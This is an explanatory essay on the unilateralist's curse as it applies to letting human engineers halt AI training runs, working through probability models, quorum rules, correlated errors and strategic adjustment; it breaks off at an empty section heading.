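# The unilateralist's curse and the right to halt AI work

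## What the curse is and how it applies to halting AI work

The unilateralist's curse is a bias in group decisions. When each of several well-meaning people can act alone on their own estimate of an action's value, the action happens more often than it should. The same bias can make groups stop things too often. Suppose twenty engineers at an AI company can each stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which an AI model learns from data. If one of them thinks it is unsafe to continue, the run stops, even though the other nineteen think it is safe.

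The one engineer may be right, since she may have seen something in the test results that the others missed. But over many such decisions, the company will stop some runs that should have gone on, even if all twenty engineers are honest and careful. Each of them is somewhat error-prone, the outcome always depends on whoever is most worried, and among twenty people somebody will often be more worried than the facts warrant. The more people the company allows to stop a run, the more often this will happen. Some industries already give that power to every employee, under the name "stop-work authority".

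A *halt right* is the power of a person or body to stop a piece of work without anyone else's consent, and a *holder* is anyone who has that right. V is the true value of continuing the work, counting everyone's interests. The work should continue if V is positive and stop if V is negative. No holder knows V, so each has to rely on an estimate.

### The original case: any one agent can act

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, mainly describe the problem for cases where any one agent can start something. They imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases them, and the average temperature drops by almost one degree. They also give a real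 example, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have done this, and it took only one. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England in 1859, partly for the hunting, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse arises when several agents can each undertake the same initiative, and its value does not depend on who carries it out. Each agent separately judges the initiative by its contribution to the common good, and any of these judgments may be too high or too low. A bad initiative goes ahead if even one agent overestimates it by enough, and the chance that someone will do so grows with the number of agents.

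The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high even when the average is about right. An auction winner who overbids loses only her own money, but the nation that releases the aerosols changes the climate for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which gives conditions under which larger groups make better judgments. The two results are compatible because, as a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth while its highest estimate tends to move further above it. Twenty engineers therefore know more together than one does, but acting only on their most extreme estimate wastes most of that knowledge.

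### When any one agent can block

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse situation, in which an initiative needs everyone and any one agent can spoil it. For example, a rehearsal may need every actor in the play, and a treaty may need every signatory to ratify it. They call such cases "formally equivalent" to the original with the sign reversed. In a *spoiler case* like that of the twenty engineers, the lowest estimate decides the outcome instead of the highest, so the group does too little rather than too much.

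Other writers have made the same point from their own experience of vetoes. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied the curse to online publishing, where an author acts unilaterally by publishing a post that everyone else thinks is harmful, and a member of a board of pre-readers does so by blocking a post that the other members think is fine. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, crediting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, called it the "bureaucrat's curse" when everyone in a group has a veto and the most pessimistic member decides. He lists this as a separate danger from the unilateralist's curse, but it is the same as the spoiler case.

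The same structure could also appear on a much larger scale than one company's engineers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a proposal to build rule-enforcing devices into AI chips. One difficulty is that any single approver of the rules might in effect be able to veto the whole industry's operations. The paper considers whether this would be desirable, since AI development would then proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. It also concedes that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

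Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the spoiler case with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except a giantess named Þökk, so Baldr had to stay. The story shows how much power a veto gives to one holdout, but it is an awkward illustration of the curse itself, because Þökk refuses to weep because she doesn't share the others' goal, not because she has misjudged the value of Baldr's return. In the medieval telling she explains that she never loved Baldr, and people suspect that she is the god Loki in disguise.

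### What the curse leaves out

The curse can arise even when no individual is selfish or biased. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, every agent works for the common good, and the agents differ only in what they think would serve it. Each agent's errors are as likely to fall on one side of the truth as on the other. The group is still biased, because under the rule the judgment at one end of the range decides the outcome. A company therefore cannot cure the problem by hiring more public-spirited engineers or by training each of them to be neither timid nor reckless. More accurate engineers would help, because their most extreme errors would be smaller.

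Some real vetoes have causes other than the curse. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution, and Bostrom and colleagues say that some of their vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. The curse covers only the second kind. It also doesn't cover disagreements about values. If an engineer halts work because she thinks no company should build such a model at any level of risk, she hasn't misjudged the risk, and better information would not change her decision. Nor does it cover bad faith, such as stopping a run to hurt a rival team. People might also invoke the curse itself in bad faith. Davis went back to the original paper because he suspected that people were citing it to justify censorship when they really wanted to protect some group's power.

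Shared error is the hardest of these to distinguish from the curse in practice. The model assumes *independent errors*, meaning that the mistakes in different people's estimates have no common cause. If all twenty engineers rely on one faulty safety test, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. In the discussion under the post, Davis calls a community-wide bias a different and harder problem. Listening to one's peers, which is the cure for the curse, does little good when they have made the same mistake.

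### Two errors and three rules

A halt right can fail through a *wrongful stop*, which halts work that should have continued, or a *missed stop*, which lets work continue when it should have stopped. How often each occurs depends on the holders' judgment and on the rule that combines their separate opinions into one outcome.

Under the *one-may-stop rule*, work halts if at least one holder says stop. Under the *one-may-proceed rule*, work goes ahead if at least one party able to do it decides to. A *quorum rule*, which can fall between these two, halts work only if at least k of the n holders say stop. With twenty engineers, the one-may-stop rule is a quorum of 1, and a majority is a quorum of 11. If any of the engineers could continue the run alone, the one-may-proceed rule is a quorum of 20, because all of them would have to agree to stop.

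When V is positive, the one-may-stop rule produces a wrongful stop if even one engineer is pessimistic enough to halt the work. When V is negative, a missed stop requires all twenty to be too optimistic, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. The one-may-proceed rule reverses this, making missed stops likely and wrongful stops rare. Raising k moves the group from the first pattern toward the second. Unless the engineers' estimates change, adjusting k can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

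Both extreme rules can hold at once, at different levels. Any engineer inside a company might be able to stop a run, while any company in the industry might be able to do the same work. An engineer's halt then stops only that run, and other companies can still advance the technology.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity. In such a situation, a person acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by the amount expected in advance to cancel the group's bias. The principle covers spoiling as well as acting, so it applies to the worried engineer as much as to the confident nation. It does not rule out stopping a run. There are three ways to comply with the principle.

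She can pool information with her colleagues. She tells them what worries her, they tell her what reassures them, and this may resolve the disagreement. It often doesn't, because talking takes time, the information may itself be dangerous to spread, and people who have heard all the same facts still disagree about whether a project is worth its risks.

She can also adjust her own estimate without talking to anyone. Her choice matters only if she is the *decisive holder*, the one whose choice changes the outcome given what the others do. Under a one-may-stop rule, she is decisive only when everyone else would let the run continue. So she should ask what the run is probably worth, given both her own worry and the fact that nineteen competent colleagues are less worried. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, advises that when many people could each block a project, each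 should raise her estimate of its benefit. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do the full calculation, which requires knowing how many others there are and how reliable they are.

Or she can keep her own opinion but defer to the group in how she acts, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". She might follow an existing law or institution, or call for a majority vote and abide by it. If no vote is possible, she can try to imagine how one would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as always letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias. The decision would no longer go to the most extreme estimate, although it would depend entirely on the tallest person's mistakes. For a real case of a new collective procedure, they cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974. It held until the Asilomar conference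 of February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research. The microbiologists halted this risky research by consensus, not by one person's veto.

Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to undertake an initiative may favor it, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means. Similarly, engineers who consider AI work too dangerous may never join an AI company, or may leave, and a vote among the rest would then lean toward continuing. A rule that lets any one person stop the work gives more weight to the dissenters who remain.

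### Whether the bias has done good

The strongest evidence against the principle is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them.

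They have several answers. People may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget those that went badly. A wider electorate that included the public might have voted for the leak. Their main reply is that even if the history is accurate, the curse could be real and still have done good. Other forces, such as excessive deference to authority, may have held people back so strongly that the curse pushed the total amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that humanity may have been lucky. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting another bias that still operates, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

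*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this concession much further. It argues that many things already discourage people from acting alone, including the urge to conform, loyalty to friends and tribe, punishment of dissenters and, above all, the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity, it says, would slow progress further. The post's heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who pressed doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. One commenter objects that the curse presupposes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church, or Ellsberg and the officials around him, did not have. That seems right, and it weakens these cases as evidence either way about the curse.

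The argument for tolerating mavericks applies only in part to stopping work. Most of its examples are people who did something new, and it rests on the few whose ideas turned out to be enormously valuable. A good decision to stop prevents a loss rather than producing a discovery, and because the loss never happens, the historical record will contain few clear examples. Petrov is the exception on the list, because he declined to pass on an alarm.

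The part about discouragement applies better here. An engineer who halts a run goes against nineteen colleagues and probably the people who decide her promotion. Companies are under pressure too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone. If such pressures prevent stops that should happen, a rule that produces extra stops might bring the total closer to the right number. The same is true if engineers tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which would not be surprising.

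But MacAskill describes the opposite pressure among effective altruists, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can. There, one strong objection can make it feel irresponsible to go ahead with a project even when going ahead is right, and people get blamed far more for what they do badly than for what they fail to do. Giving everyone in such a group a veto would add to its excessive caution. An AI company racing its competitors probably has the reverse problem. Still, a company that takes halt rights seriously will also protect the people who use them, and as that protection succeeds, the discouragement that justified the extra stops will fade.

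Armstrong thinks that society usually keeps the curse in check. For example, a researcher can send a doubtful drug candidate to the next stage because later trials will look for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most where no such safeguards exist, and he named future AI as a new, under-regulated technology with a small chance of disaster. In such a field a missed stop could do great harm, so the *loss ratio*, the harm from a missed stop divided by the harm from a wrongful stop, matters a lot. Anyone who wants to hand out halt rights over AI work therefore has to work out how large the bias toward stopping is and whether it is worth having.

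## How the number of holders changes the chance of error

Bostrom and colleagues give a simple model for calculating the size of the bias. Each holder's estimate of V is the true value plus a random error, and she says stop if her estimate is negative. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A run with V = +1 is therefore worth continuing, but only by about the size of a typical error in one holder's estimate.

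The original model mainly estimates how often a group wrongly starts something. Most of the figures below come from applying it to wrongful stops and then changing its assumptions. They are calculations, not measurements of real engineers.

### From one engineer to twenty

Suppose V = +1, so the run should continue. An engineer wrongly says stop only if her error is below −1, which happens with probability p = 0.159, or about one time in six. She lets the run continue with probability q = 1 − p = 0.841. Under the one-may-stop rule, the run continues only if all n holders let it. Their errors are independent, so the run continues with probability q^n and is wrongly stopped with probability 1 − q^n.

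If V = −1, the run should stop. It continues only if every holder errs, which has probability p^n.

| Holders | Wrongful stop (V = +1) | Missed stop (V = −1) | Average lowest error in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | −1.0 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | −1.2 |
| 20 | 96.8% | about 1 in 10^16 | −1.9 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | practically never | −2.5 |

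The wrongful-stop figures match those in the original paper, where the signs are reversed. In that paper, a bad initiative has V = −1, and an agent wrongly carries it out if her error is above +1. The two tails of a bell curve are the same size, so the chance is again 0.159 for one agent and 1 − q^n for the group. Bostrom and colleagues say the group's chance passes 50% with four agents, but the formula gives 49.9% for four, so it takes five.

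The last column shows where the bias comes from. With twenty engineers, the lowest error averages −1.9, so the lowest estimate of a run worth +1 averages about −0.9, and somebody will nearly always want to stop it. The first few added holders raise the chance of a wrongful stop the most. Going from one holder to five adds 42 percentage points, while going from twenty to a hundred adds only three, because the chance is already close to 100% with twenty.

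In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of error approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have a maximum size and V is further from zero than that maximum, in which case nobody gets the sign wrong. For example, if no engineer could misjudge a run by more than two units, no number of holders would wrongly stop a run worth three units. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, but very large ones are so rare that excellent work is still fairly safe. At least one of twenty holders would wrongly stop a run worth +2 about 37% of the time, and a run worth +3 less than 3% of the time.

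With twenty holders, a run that is barely worth doing is almost always stopped, but little is lost when it is. The expected loss (V times the chance of a wrongful stop) is greatest for runs that are good but not obviously good, at around V = +1.4.

Better judgment alone is unlikely to solve the problem. With twenty holders and a run worth +1, the standard deviation of their errors would have to fall from 1 to about 0.36 to bring the chance of a wrongful stop down to 5%. A company will usually find it easier to change the rule.

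### Requiring more than one alarm

If there are five holders and a quorum of k must agree to halt a run, they will wrongly stop a good run when at least k of them mistake it for a bad one, and they will fail to stop a bad run when fewer than k of them recognize it as bad.

| Quorum (of 5) | Wrongful stop (V = +1) | Missed stop (V = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one may stop) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% |
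| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% |
| 5 (one may proceed) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring a second alarm cuts wrongful stops by about 40 percentage points and adds only about a quarter of a point to missed stops. Requiring a third cuts wrongful stops by another 15 points and adds nearly 3 points to missed stops, which is still worthwhile unless missed stops are much more harmful than wrongful ones. If both errors do equal harm and good and bad runs are equally common, the majority rule is best.

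That fits the theorem Condorcet published in 1785. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states it for an odd number of voters who decide independently between two options that are equally likely to be right. If each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If it is below one half, a larger group does worse. In the halting model, one engineer is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of five is right 97% of the time, while a majority vote of twenty-one is wrong only about once in 8,400 decisions. Adding engineers therefore makes both errors rarer under the majority rule, but makes wrongful stops nearly certain under the one-may-stop rule.

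The engineers could do better still by averaging their estimates instead of counting votes. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a group that acts on the average is wrong 1.3% of the time. Voting is a little less accurate because it counts a slightly worried engineer the same as a very worried one. In a five-agent comparison, Bostrom and colleagues found that majority voting came close to the payoff of a group that knew the true value.

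A quorum that suits a small team can fail in a large one. Suppose a company requires two alarms to stop a run and then grows from five holders to twenty. The chance of a wrongful stop rises from 18% to 85%, because a group of twenty is more likely to include two mistaken people. With a quorum of four, the chance is still 39%. Only a quorum of seven or more brings it below 3%, and with seven the group still misses only about one bad run in ten million.

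### When is a lone alarm enough?

A missed stop and a wrongful stop usually do unequal harm, which the loss ratio accounts for. Bad runs are also usually less common than good ones, which the prior odds account for. The prior odds are the odds that a run is bad before anyone has examined it. If one run in a hundred is bad, the prior odds are 1 to 99.

The loss ratio must be separate from how bad the run looks. The worrying case is a run that would do enormous harm but looks only slightly different from a good one. If a disastrous run looked a thousand times worse than a mildly bad one, every engineer would spot it and no rule would be needed. So the holders' estimates still center on +1 for a good run and −1 for a bad one, however much harm continuing the bad run would do.

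An engineer says stop with probability q if the run is bad and p if it is good. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, each alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the run is bad by q/p, which is about 5.3. Each engineer who has examined the run and lets it continue divides the odds by the same number. After k alarms and n − k such silences, the odds are the prior odds times (q/p)^(2k − n). Halting is worthwhile if those odds times the loss ratio exceed 1, which is the same as

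prior odds × loss ratio > (q/p)^(n − 2k).

The right-hand side is 5.3 cubed, or about 149, for one alarm among five holders. If the run was equally likely to be good or bad to begin with, a lone alarm justifies a halt only when a missed stop is more than about 149 times as harmful as a wrongful stop. With twenty holders, the threshold is about 10^13 times. If only one run in a hundred is bad, both thresholds are 99 times higher.

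The figure for twenty is absurdly large because it comes from taking the model literally. If nineteen people with independent errors have all examined a run and found it good, they are almost certainly right, and one colleague's mild disagreement barely matters. But how strongly she disagrees can matter a lot. Suppose four of five engineers put the run at +1. If the fifth puts it at −0.1, justifying a halt at even prior odds takes a loss ratio of about 2,400. If she puts it at −3, a ratio of about 7.4 is enough. A rule that only counts people saying stop treats these cases the same, which is a good reason to ask her what she saw.

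### How many holders, and what quorum?

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general version of this problem for organizations that accept or reject projects. Each decision-maker in their analysis sometimes rejects good projects and sometimes accepts bad ones. They compared two extremes, which they called a hierarchy and a polyarchy. In a hierarchy every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy any single unit can approve it. Continuing a training run corresponds to approving a project, so a hierarchy uses the one-may-stop rule and a polyarchy uses the one-may-proceed rule.

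Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees with any quorum between those of a polyarchy and a hierarchy. They derive a condition for the best quorum, which reduces to the inequality above when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely. They also show that hierarchies do better relative to committees, and committees relative to polyarchies, as the projects on offer get worse. With equal error rates, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members become more accurate.

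The halting model gives the same result in numbers. At even prior odds, these are the smallest numbers of alarms that justify a halt:

| Loss ratio | 5 holders | 20 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 51 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 6 | 46 |

A higher loss ratio lowers the best quorum by the same number of votes whatever the size of the group. A ratio of 1,000 lowers it by about two votes. In a group of five, that reduces the quorum from a majority to a single person, but in a group of a hundred it hardly matters.

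The zero in the table means that the run should stop even if all five engineers want to continue, because at a loss ratio of a million their judgments are too weak to justify the risk. For five holders, the one-may-stop rule is the best quorum only when the loss ratio is between about 149 and 4,200. Below that range, the company should require more than one alarm to stop the run. Above it, the company shouldn't start the run without better evidence.

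Companies that still want the one-may-stop rule, because it is simple or protects dissenters, can choose how many people get a halt right. Sah and Stiglitz's formula for the best number of levels in a hierarchy also gives the best number of holders if the cost of reviews is left out. If both errors are equally bad and the prior odds are even, one or two holders do equally well and a third makes things worse. If a missed stop is 100 times worse than a wrongful one, the best number is four. It rises to six at 1,000 times and ten at a million, so even then the model does not favor giving everyone a halt right.

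A larger group with a quorum makes fewer errors than a small group in which anyone can stop the run. At a loss ratio of 1,000, six holders under the one-may-stop rule stop 65% of good runs and miss one bad run in about 63,000. Twenty holders with a quorum of eight stop less than 1% of good runs and miss about one bad run in a million. The drawback is that all twenty have to study the run. Sah and Stiglitz treat this effort as central, and note that a hierarchy can reduce it by dropping a project at the first rejection. But they expect a hierarchy to be the slowest of the three arrangements if the approvals come one after another, and speed matters in a race with competitors.

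### What a silent colleague has seen

All these results depend on counting silence as evidence that the run is good, which only makes sense if the silent engineers examined the same thing. An engineer may say nothing because she was busy with another project, and then her silence has no bearing on whether the run is safe.

If only the engineer who raised the alarm examined the run, the calculation leaves out her four colleagues. At even prior odds, her alarm then justifies a halt at any loss ratio above 0.19, even if a missed stop would do much less harm than a wrongful one. Each colleague who also examined the run and found it good multiplies that threshold by 5.3, raising it to 1 with one such colleague, 5.3 with two, 28 with three and 149 with all four.

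Often nobody knows which colleagues examined the run. If there is a one-in-two chance that each silent colleague examined it, the threshold for a lone alarm is about 1.2 among five holders and about 1,250 among twenty. Most of the case against the lone alarm therefore came from assuming that everyone had examined the run. A company that wants to discount lone alarms should first find out how many people read the test results.

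The general theory of voting rules leads to the same conclusion. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a fixed-size committee choosing between two options. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives its own proof that this rule is a weighted vote. The weights depend on how reliable the members are, and the quota depends partly on the prior odds and on how bad each of the two errors would be. A member who is no more likely to favor an option when it is right than when it is wrong gets a weight of zero, as would an engineer who lets every run continue because she never looks.

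Holders may also be responsible for different dangers. Suppose a biologist checks whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and a security engineer checks whether it could break into computers. The engineer's silence is not evidence about the biological risk, so it is no reason to discount the biologist's alarm. If the odds of a real biological danger are 1 to 10 before she checks, her alarm justifies a halt at any loss ratio above about 1.9.

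Five specialists who each raise a false alarm on 15.9% of good runs will together still stop 58% of those runs, as before. Dividing the work among them doesn't reduce the bias toward stopping, but it can make the bias worth accepting, because each specialist can catch dangers that nobody else in the group could.

### Shared errors

Even if every engineer examines the run, they may all rely on the same safety test or the same optimistic manager. Suppose that half the variance of each engineer's error comes from a shared cause and half is independent. At V = +1, the one-may-stop rule then stops a good run 41% of the time with five holders and 65% with twenty, compared with 58% and 97% when errors are fully independent. The rates are lower because engineers who share errors disagree less, so it is rarer for only one of them to be alarmed.

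Missed stops, by contrast, become more common, rising from 0.01% to 1.5% with five holders and from practically never to about one in 650 with twenty. The main appeal of the one-may-stop rule is that somebody will catch a bad run, which depends on people making different mistakes.

A lone alarm is also much more credible when the holders' errors are correlated, because engineers who relied on the same test do not each provide separate evidence against it. At even prior odds, a lone alarm among five holders justifies a halt if the loss ratio is above about 6, compared with 149 if errors are independent. Among twenty holders, the threshold falls from 10^13 to about 59.

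Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If half the variance in engineers' opinions is shared, the average opinion of twenty engineers is as precise as that of 1.9 independent engineers, and adding more engineers cannot raise this number above two.

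Asking people to work separately won't necessarily make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence, and most theorems in the tradition of Condorcet assume both. Engineers, for example, become competent partly by studying the same results and learning the same methods, which gives them a common source of error. However, Bostrom and colleagues cite work showing that a certain level of correlation does not reduce the performance of majority voting.

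Companies can also adapt the rule for voters who tend to make the same mistakes. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping these voters into blocs, letting each bloc reach its own decision, and then weighing those decisions against each other. For halting, that could mean giving one vote to each team that ran its own tests, rather than to each engineer.

Everyone may also share a constant bias. If a team is too optimistic about its own work, the extra stops under the one-may-stop rule partly make up for it. When each of five engineers overrates the run by one unit, that rule stops a good run 11% of the time and misses a bad one 3% of the time, while the majority rule misses half of the bad runs.

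The result is the same if the engineers have no bias but say stop only when their estimate is below −1. A lone alarm then justifies a halt at a loss ratio of only about 0.66, because an alarm from someone who rarely raises false ones should be taken more seriously. The case for the one-may-stop rule depends heavily on how readily people use it, and they may use it more or less readily once they know that others can stop the run too.

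### Unequal expertise

The simple quorum also assumes that all engineers are equally good judges. Shapley and Grofman show how to weight the votes when some engineers judge better than others, a result they also credit to Nitzan and Paroush. If errors are independent and both options are equally likely to be right, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. A person who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Taking logarithms of these odds gives the first person's vote more than five times the weight of the second's.

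In one example, two members of a group of five are each right 90% of the time, and the other three are each right 60% of the time. If one of the two more accurate members decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote of all five is right less often, 87.7% of the time. The best rule is right 92.7% of the time. It lets the two more accurate members decide if they agree, and goes by a majority vote of the other three if they don't.

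The one-may-stop rule works badly for this group because it gives everyone's alarm the same weight. If only the two experts have halt rights, they wrongly stop 19% of good runs. Giving halt rights to the other three as well raises this to 83% and lowers missed stops from 1% to 0.06%. If all five have examined the run and only one is worried, halting is right at a loss ratio above about 3.4 when that person is an expert, and above about 120 when that person is one of the weaker judges.

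People can also be good at recognizing one kind of run and bad at recognizing the other. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a doctor whose test over-diagnoses a disease, so he judges sick patients well and healthy ones badly. Suppose an engineer's safety test is similarly oversensitive, and she says stop for 99% of bad runs but also for half of good ones. A stop from her only doubles the odds that the run is bad, while her approval divides them by fifty. Her approval is therefore valuable, but if she can stop runs alone, she will stop half of the good ones. The lab should ask for her opinion on every run but not let it alone decide whether the run stops.

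### Different values

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organization wants the same thing and differs only in judgment. If engineers also disagree about what counts as a good outcome, their verdicts vary more. If differences in values add as much variance as errors of judgment do, then at V = +1 the chance that at least one holder says stop is 75% with five holders and 99.6% with twenty.

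A stop that comes from different values is not a misjudgment, so calling it wrongful requires a standard for V that doesn't depend on any one engineer's values. For cases with no obviously correct answer, Shapley and Grofman suggest using the choice that a majority of an infinitely large population of voters would be expected to make. This makes it possible to calculate the chance of error again, but it assumes that the majority's values are the ones that should count, which a dissenting engineer would dispute.

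Errors and differences in values also produce different patterns of stops over time. An engineer who misjudges one run may well judge the next one correctly, so mistaken alarms come from different people from month to month, whereas an engineer whose values differ will keep objecting to the same kind of run. If one person accounts for most of a company's stops, different values are a likely explanation, although she could also have a bad test. If her values do differ, a higher quorum would silence her concern without correcting any mistake.

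### Repeated chances to stop

A training run can last for months, and holders can reconsider it as new results come in. If five holders each review a run four times, and their errors are independent each time, they have twenty chances to stop it by mistake. The probability that they stop a good run is then 97%, the same as with twenty holders who each review it once or one holder who reviews it twenty times.

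Repeated reviews raise the chance of a wrong stop under quorum rules too. A majority of five wrongly stops a good run 3.1% of the time in a single review, but has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in twenty reviews if the errors in each are independent. A company that reviews a run every week therefore needs a stricter standard at each review than one that decides once, at least if a stop is final.

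An engineer's errors are rarely fully independent from one review to the next. If she trusted a faulty test in the first week, she will probably trust it in the second. The more her opinion persists, the less each new review adds to the chance of a wrongful stop and to the chance of catching a bad run.

Whether a stop can be reversed also matters. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, although undoing them wastes resources and can lead people who disagree to keep reversing each other. Suppose each halt lasts only until the next weekly review, when the holders judge the run afresh. A good run is then idle in about 3% of weeks under a majority of five, compared with 58% under the one-may-stop rule. The majority still has a 47% chance of at least one wrongful stop over twenty weeks, but this is only a nuisance because each stop can be reversed at the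 next review.

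## What people do when they know that others can also stop

The figures so far apply to engineers who each say stop whenever their own estimate is negative, without considering their colleagues. But each engineer knows that her colleagues can also halt the run, which gives her two reasons to hold back. If they are all letting it continue, she may be the one who has misjudged it. And if stopping it would be bad for her, she may prefer to leave that to one of them. Holding back for either reason makes wrongful stops rarer and missed stops more common.

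### Adjusting for what the others think

Careful bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding what they would think the item is worth if they learned they had won, which is less than their first estimate. Economists call this bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the unilateralist's curse. Under their approach, an engineer would estimate the run's value assuming that she is the most pessimistic person in the group.

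"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" calculates the best adjustment for agents who can each start an initiative alone. In this calculation, the initiatives' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the agents' estimates have the same spread. With two agents, each should act only if she estimates the initiative's value to be above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1. For halting, the signs reverse, so if two people can each stop a run, each should do so only if she estimates its value to be below −0.54. With four people, the threshold is −1.

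With two holders, each should stop the run if their estimate of V is below −0.54. Suppose an engineer's estimate is exactly −0.54. Half of the variation in estimates is error, so her best guess at V, before she considers her colleague, is half of that, or −0.27. But her stop matters only if her colleague would let the run continue, which means that his estimate is above −0.54. Learning this would raise her best guess by 0.27, to zero, so she should be indifferent between stopping and continuing.

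The table extends this calculation to twenty holders. Under these assumptions the average run is worth nothing, so a group that continues every run or stops every run gains nothing on average. The table gives each group's average gain as a percentage of the average gain of a group that always knew V.

| Holders | Adjusted threshold | Gain if all stop at any negative estimate | Gain if all use the adjusted threshold | Gain if they average their estimates |
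|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | −0.54 | 71% | 77% | 82% |
| 4 | −1 | 58% | 82% | 89% |
| 20 | −1.84 | 23% | 89% | 98% |

Twenty engineers do much worse than one without the adjustment and considerably better with it, even though they never talk to each other and any of them can still stop the run. The adjustment works because it discards weak alarms, which are usually mistaken, and keeps strong ones. For a run worth +1, it lowers the chance of a wrongful stop from 50% to 9% with four engineers, and from 97% to 4% with twenty. The drawback is that four engineers fail to stop 6% of runs worth −1, and twenty fail to stop about 1%.

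These gains depend on everyone adjusting. The thresholds of Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the agents know how V and the errors vary, that their errors are independent, and that the others are using the same strategy. Suppose instead that three of four engineers still stop at any negative estimate. Their willingness to continue is then stronger evidence that the run is good, so the fourth should stop only if her own estimate is below about −2.5. Whatever she does, the other three will still wrongly stop 40% of runs worth +1.

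People who share a goal would have no reason to abandon the adjustment once all of them had adopted it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers agents who have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. He proves that the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Because the agents are identical, a small change by one of them shifts the expected result by one nth as much as the same change by all n. So if no small change by the whole group would help, no change by a single agent will help either. The proof is about starting something, but it applies equally to stopping.

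His theorem has two limits. It covers only strategies that all the agents share, and he points out that giving them different roles might produce a better result. When the best shared strategy sometimes has agents choose at random whether to act, the equilibrium is also weak, because a single agent can change how often she acts in those cases without making the result worse. She therefore has no incentive to keep to the right frequency.

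Whether people reason this way is a separate question. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post that applies game theory to the curse, cites work by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) on federal auctions, where firms avoided the winner's curse by bidding rationally. That is encouraging, but a firm that overpays loses its own money and soon finds out, whereas an engineer who wrongly stops a run may never learn that it was safe.

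### What strategic jurors do with their doubts

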